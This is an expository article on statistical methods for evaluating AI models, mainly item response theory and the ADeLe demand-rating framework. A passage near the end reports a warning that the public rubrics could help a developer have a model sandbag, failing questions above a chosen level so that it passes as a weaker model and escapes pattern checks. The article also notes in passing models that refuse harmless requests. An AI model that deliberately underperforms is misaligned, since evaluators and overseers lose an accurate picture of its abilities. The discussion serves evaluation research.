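Large human testing programmes have thousands of test-takers, but an AI benchmark may have only a hundred models from which to estimate the properties of thousands of items. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 conditions based on six real benchmarks and compared four ways of fitting item response models. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item values when there were few AI models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

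Faster computation can make item response theory (IRT) workable on more benchmarks, but it can't make up for having too few subjects, and neither can testing the same model again. Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026), in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models*, found that a standard IRT program failed on four of six benchmarks, even with 2,211 language models as subjects. Their own method handled all six and ran at least 41 times faster than the best alternative. According to Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, the error in an item's estimated values shrinks with the square root of the number of subjects, so halving the error takes four times as many subjects.

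One partial remedy is to assume in advance that extreme values are unlikely. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their language models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items in one half and checked them in the other. On two benchmarks, those items kept only 28% and 38% of their discrimination, compared with 68% and 76% when the assumption was added.

Takayama and Shimizu get more information from each subject by using the probability that a language model gives to the right option, not just whether it picks that option. In their simulations, adding 50 subjects of this kind to 100 scored only as right or wrong helped slightly more than adding another 100 scored only as right or wrong. However, many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities. The two kinds of data also may not be equivalent, since right-or-wrong answers tended to give higher ability estimates for 22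 models with both.

Related models are a harder problem. Developers often build new models from existing ones, and related models tend to make the same mistakes. When Takayama and Shimizu plotted ability against average probability for questions on government and politics, models derived from Mistral, a French company's open model, formed a separate band. They got higher abilities than other models with the same average because they did better on the highly weighted items. Land and Bikel left out models until no two had answer patterns with a correlation of 0.8 or more. This removes near-copies but shrinks an already small sample.

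An AI agent's score depends partly on the software around the model, as GPT-6 Astra's two results on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The Stanford AIMS Lab therefore treats the model and its software as one subject and estimates the ability of the pair.

### One ability or several

The formulas above give each subject a single ability, which is sometimes wrong. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47% of the differences between language models across the eight safety benchmarks, while three factors explained 77%. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. This strictness raises scores on some tests and lowers them on others, so a single "safety ability" would describe it poorly.

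*Multidimensional* IRT gives each subject several abilities. The researcher must then decide whether strength in one can make up for weakness in another. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) calls abilities compensatory if it can and non-compensatory if it can't. More abilities also mean more numbers to estimate from the same table. Hofmann and colleagues settled on a separate ability for each of their six benchmarks after getting worse results from multidimensional models and from a single ability across all six. Lee's analysis similarly gives separate ECI scores, with GPT-6 Astra at 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering.

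Studies using factor analysis, which infers a few hidden variables from the correlations between tests, have reached different results on how many abilities language models have. In 2023 Ryan Burnell, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. A year later David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found one general factor, along with a narrower one for knowledge and reading. The two studies used different tests and different models, so comparing them doesn't show which of these led to the different results.

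Changing which models are tested can be enough to make a general factor appear. Suppose one strong model scores 80 in mathematics and 90 in writing, and another scores 90 and 80. Among strong models, being better at one seems to go with being worse at the other. If we add two weak models, one scoring 20 and 30 and the other 30 and 20, the correlation across all four is 0.95 and a general factor appears, even though the strong models haven't changed. For this reason, a sample that runs from tiny models to huge ones will tend to produce a general factor, while a sample of models of similar ability may not.

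Psychometricians call such a result *population-dependent*. If IRT's formula were exactly right, a different sample of subjects would give the same item difficulties, apart from a shift or stretch of the whole scale. This improves on counting how many people fail an item, but the formula is only an approximation. Takayama and Shimizu estimated that 121 of 270 high-school mathematics items had no discrimination in a sample of mostly older open models. The remaining items were very hard for those models, so many of their right answers were probably guesses. In a sample of stronger models, the same items might well have separated good mathematicians from bad ones.

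### Answers that depend on each other

IRT also assumes that, once a subject's ability is known, its answer to one question gives no further information about its answer to another. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) states this assumption explicitly. Benchmarks violate the assumption when several questions share a text or when a program generates many variants of one problem. For example, a subject that misreads a shared text may miss all the questions about it.

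The main problem with treating related items as independent is false precision. In the one-parameter model, 100 well-chosen independent items give a standard error of 0.2 in ability. If the 100 are really ten items, each in ten nearly identical versions, the true standard error is about 0.63, but the formula still gives 0.2. Psychometricians can treat related items as a group and estimate what the group has in common if someone has recorded which items are related.

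Xu and colleagues keep the assumption and add a second kind of evidence, the length of a language model's written reasoning. In their sample of over 80 open models, the more able ones wrote more, and including length made the ability estimates better at predicting answers to new questions. The link between ability and length could weaken if developers train strong models to reason briefly, so researchers would need to check it in each new sample.

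### Items outside the table

A fitted IRT model can predict how a known subject will do on any item in the data, including one that the subject hasn't tried. It can't do this for a new item because it has no estimate of that item's difficulty. To get one, testers must first give the item to a range of subjects, which produces many of the results that the prediction was meant to replace.

Very hard items cause a similar problem inside the table. Items that none of the original subjects solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty, as Hofmann and colleagues point out. A stronger system soon reaches those items, and their difficulty estimates don't show which are harder. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with newer systems, which keeps the scale useful but makes it depend on whichever systems are current.

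*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) returns to the C-test because the difficulty of its items can be calculated before any person or machine has solved them. For questions that aren't such simple puzzles, a tester who wants to know the difficulty in advance has to work it out from the content of the question.

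## Do ability profiles explain and predict what a language model can do?

ADeLe, short for Annotated Demand Levels, determines a question's difficulty from its text. A language model rates how much of each of 18 abilities the question requires, before any subject has tried to answer it. Lexin Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues published the method in *Nature* in 2026 as *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

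ADeLe's forerunner was the *measurement layout*, which John Burden, Hernández-Orallo and others introduced in 2023. A measurement layout is a statistical model of how a task's demands and a system's abilities together produce success or failure. Researchers can use it to infer a system's abilities from its results. But experts had to design each layout and label the test items, so the method remained limited to narrow areas such as navigation and vision. ADeLe uses a language model to label the items.

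### Rating the questions

Each ability has a rubric that describes six demand levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (very high), with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, and five cover areas of knowledge. A puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved without her knowing might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

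The other two rubrics cover complications that can distort a test. *Atypicality* is how unusual a question is, which matters because a model may have memorised common ones. *Volume* reflects how long a competent person would need to answer, which matters because longer questions leave more room for slips. If a question consists of ten easy additions, a subject that gets each one right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. A nineteenth number, *unguessability*, comes from the answer format and is 75% for a question with four options.

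Zhou and colleagues wanted level 3 in chemistry to be comparable to level 3 in logic. Their rule of thumb puts a question at level 3 if a random group of 1,000 people would almost always include someone who can answer it, and at level 4 if it takes a group of 10,000. This means that about 3 people in 1,000 could answer a level 3 question, and about 3 in 10,000 a level 4 question. The researchers didn't test the questions on such groups. Their scale therefore still relies on human norms, which Hernández-Orallo had wanted to avoid, but the population is imagined. However, the ratings don't change when someone releases a new AI model.

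GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 rubrics. Five people checked a sample of 50 questions per rubric, with three people rating each question and discussing any large disagreements. Agreement was measured by comparing the spread of the ratings with the spread of random ones. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and researchers usually accept 0.7. GPT-4o's agreement with the human consensus averaged 0.86, compared with 0.83 among the humans before their discussions.

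All five raters co-wrote the paper, and outsiders working only from the rubrics might agree less. Agreement was lowest, at 0.75, for knowledge of applied sciences. On that rubric, GPT-4o gave a 4 to a multiple-choice question about the results of fertilization, while the humans gave it a 0.

### From ratings to an ability

To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, Zhou and colleagues plot its success against the natural-science ratings, using only a "dominant" slice of the questions. At level 3, for example, they keep only questions rated 3 in natural science and no higher than 3 on any other rubric. Without this filter, a model might fail a question that needs little natural science but a lot of logic, and the failure would wrongly count against its knowledge of natural science.

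For Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, this left 3,785 questions, most of them at level 4. The model answered 62% of the questions correctly, but fewer than 40% of those at level 5. Zhou and colleagues fitted a falling S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level. The curve crossed 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's ability in natural science, so the model should fail about half of the questions at that level and some easier ones. They calculate ability as the area under the curve, as in Hernández-Orallo's book, but this gives the same number when the curve starts near 100%.

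Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower the model's score from 62% to below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because every level with at least 100 questions has the same weight in the fit. Testing other models wouldn't change the 4.3 either, whereas IRT estimates can change depending on which subjects are tested.

The slice doesn't fully isolate an ability, because it allows ties. A question rated 4 in both natural science and logic goes into both slices, so a model that fails it for lack of logic also scores lower in natural science. Such ties are likely when demands rise together. Ratings for forming new concepts and abstractions, for example, correlate above 0.8 with two other demands. Zhou and colleagues reply that even a correlation of 0.8 allows questions that are high on one demand and zero on the other. That is a good reason to treat the two abilities as distinct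 in theory, but the battery needs enough of those questions to separate them in practice. In their supplement, they accept that the estimates depend on how the demands are correlated in the battery.

### Comparing a profile with a question

The 18 abilities make up the model's ability profile. Zhou and colleagues illustrate its use with a model that has only four abilities, at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that the model will fail because its second ability is at level 2 and the question demands level 4.

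To turn this into a number, one can apply the one-parameter IRT formula to each gap between ability and demand:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Gap | 1 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of meeting the demand | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the predicted chance of success is 0.12. If the model has to meet all four demands and the chances are independent, the prediction is their product, 0.07. The geometric mean of the four chances is 0.52. The same profile and question therefore give either a confident prediction of failure or roughly even odds, depending on whether strengths can make up for a weakness.

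The more abilities a geometric mean includes, the less a single weakness lowers it. If 17 of the chances are 0.95 and one is 0.12, the mean is 0.85. That makes little sense for a question that needs chemistry the model doesn't know, since being good at spelling and arithmetic won't help.

### What the profiles showed

Benchmarks also have profiles, made up of the demand levels of their questions. Zhou and colleagues found that many benchmarks lack demands they should have or include demands they shouldn't. A set of civil service questions meant to measure logical reasoning also places considerable demands on most of the other abilities. Several tests of reasoning about time cover such a narrow range of difficulty that they barely distinguish good reasoners from very good ones.

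This helps explain why researchers disagree about whether language models can reason. GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, requires only low levels of reasoning, and high scores on it are common. OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, has an easy part that mostly requires reasoning around level 3 and a hard part that mostly requires level 4. One 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 61.8% on the easy part and 13.3% on the hard part. The two scores are consistent if the model's reasoning ability lies between those levels.

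In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee and colleagues gave models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi and added pieces until the models failed. The paper became a popular argument that language models cannot reason. Zhou and colleagues found that adding pieces mainly increased the puzzles' volume, while their reasoning demands stayed in the middle of the scale, and they attribute the failures to volume. This explanation is persuasive only if one accepts that carrying out a long plan without a mistake is not part of reasoning, which is true by definition under the rubrics.

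Among the 15 language models profiled from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek, larger models knew more, and a small model trained on a large one's output kept less of its knowledge than of its reasoning. Models trained to reason at length before answering were better at logic and mathematics. They were also better at picking out relevant information and understanding other minds, even with only 7 billion parameters. In the Meta and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly better than the second-largest at almost every ability.

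The knowledge result is fairly safe because it appears within families of similar models. The effect of reasoning training is less certain. Zhou and colleagues let the reasoning models write up to 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) per answer and the others only 2,000, so some of the gain may come from the higher limit. The result for understanding other minds comes from only about 300 questions, 13 of them at level 5, and Zhou and colleagues urge caution about it.

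### Predicting success on new questions

Zhou and colleagues make their main predictions with a separate predictor for each language model, not with the ability profiles. Each predictor is a random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees. It learns from the 19 numbers for each question and from whether the model answered correctly, then estimates the model's chance of success on other questions.

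They measure how well this works by AUROC. Take one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, both at random. AUROC is the probability that the predictor gave the first question the higher chance of success. A predictor that guesses gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. The averages below give more weight to the stronger language models:

| Predictor | Familiar benchmarks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
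|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Six of the 19 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| One rating of general difficulty | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Language model trained on the questions' text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

"New" means that Zhou and colleagues kept whole tasks or whole benchmarks out of the training data. The two predictors that work from the text do well on familiar material, but their performance drops more than that of the demand ratings when the benchmark changes, probably because they have learned quirks of the benchmarks they trained on. The demand ratings also give more realistic probabilities. Their forecasts on new benchmarks are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

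Ability profiles look less impressive when compared with a single rating of general difficulty, which Zhou and colleagues obtained by having GPT-4o rate each question from 1 to 5. On new benchmarks, where prediction would be most useful, using 18 rubrics and unguessability instead of the single rating raises the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.75. For the two largest DeepSeek reasoning models, the single rating did slightly better than the full set. The full set still gives more realistic probabilities on new benchmarks, where forecasts from the single rating were off by about 9 percentage points.

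Predictions on new benchmarks are almost as good with six of the 19 ratings as with all of them. The six are unguessability, knowledge of formal sciences, logical reasoning, abstraction, identifying relevant information and knowing the limits of one's knowledge. Zhou and colleagues defend keeping the other dimensions because the most useful ones differ between families of models and may differ on other benchmarks. Existing benchmarks also contain few questions about, say, social understanding, so they offer little opportunity to test whether that rating is useful. This is a fair reason to keep the other dimensions for now, but it doesn't show that they improve predictions.

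The choice of rater seems to matter little as long as the rater is a capable model. GPT-4o rated the questions and was also the most predictable of the 15 models, which could have happened because it rates questions as hard when it can't answer them itself. But it was still the most predictable when a DeepSeek model did the rating, and the average AUROCs hardly changed (0.84, 0.81 and 0.74).

The ability profiles did less well on their own. Zhou and colleagues also predicted success with a formula like the one in the four-ability example, adding a term for unguessability and trying several kinds of average. The best, a compromise between the geometric and the ordinary mean, reached an AUROC of 0.76 on the same battery that had supplied the abilities. That is only a little above the 0.73 for one difficulty rating, although the formula is at a disadvantage because it doesn't learn how much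 each ability matters. So the good predictions mostly support the demand ratings and are weaker evidence that the 18 abilities are the right description of a model.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the research for a general audience, says that comparing a model's ability profile with a task's demands predicts success on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to come from the predictor's AUROCs for those two models on familiar benchmarks, which were 0.88 and 0.87. On unfamiliar tasks, they were 0.85 and 0.84. AUROC measures how well the predictor ranks pairs of questions, not the percentage of its forecasts that are right.

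### Models that outgrow the battery

The strongest model in the paper is OpenAI's o1, from December 2024. It answered 84% of the questions correctly, including a good share of those at level 5. On new benchmarks, its success was harder to predict than GPT-4o's, with an AUROC of 0.71 against 0.83. Zhou and colleagues attribute this largely to a shortage of very hard questions.

The shortage of hard questions also affects the ability estimates. To make every curve eventually come down, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero at level 20, and they give this invented point half of the total weight in the fit. It makes little difference for a model whose success drops below 50% within the data. But if a model solved 80% of the questions at every level up to 5, its results would not show where its success falls to 50%. The fit would still produce an ability somewhere above 5, and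 the number would depend mainly on the choice of level 20. It is reasonable to assume that every model eventually fails, but finding the level where it fails requires harder questions.

Several generations of stronger models have appeared since o1. Microsoft mentions that GPT-5 showed gains in logic, mathematics and interpreting what users want, but gives no profile for it. In May 2026 the project's page, *ADeLe v1.0* (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence), still offered the first version of the battery and the profiles of the original 15 models. Zhou and colleagues plan to add harder questions and a second set of rubrics that would split the current top level into levels 5 to 10. Old results would remain usable because the lower levels would keep their meaning.

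### Abilities and propensities

A profile also assumes that the model tries to answer correctly. If the model deliberately underperforms, which AI researchers call *sandbagging*, its success rates and estimated abilities fall. Zhou and colleagues warn that the public rubrics could help a dishonest developer do this convincingly. The developer could use them to rate the questions, then have the model fail those above a chosen level. The resulting curve would look like that of an honest but weaker model, so checks for unlikely patterns of answers would be unlikely to detect the sandbagging.

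Even an accurate ability profile describes only what a model can do, not what it tends to do (its *propensities*). Two models with the same knowledge of medicine may differ in how readily they give risky recommendations, and their scores on the 18 abilities would not show the difference. Zhou and colleagues invite other researchers to write rubrics for propensities that matter for safety or fairness, and Hernández-Orallo has been giving talks on the subject.

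The curves used for abilities won't work unchanged for propensities. It makes sense for an ability curve only to fall as demands rise, because more ability should never make success less likely. But too much or too little of a propensity can be bad. A medical assistant that takes too many risks is dangerous, and one that takes none may refuse to recommend anything. The best level of risk-taking would be somewhere in between and would depend on the patient.
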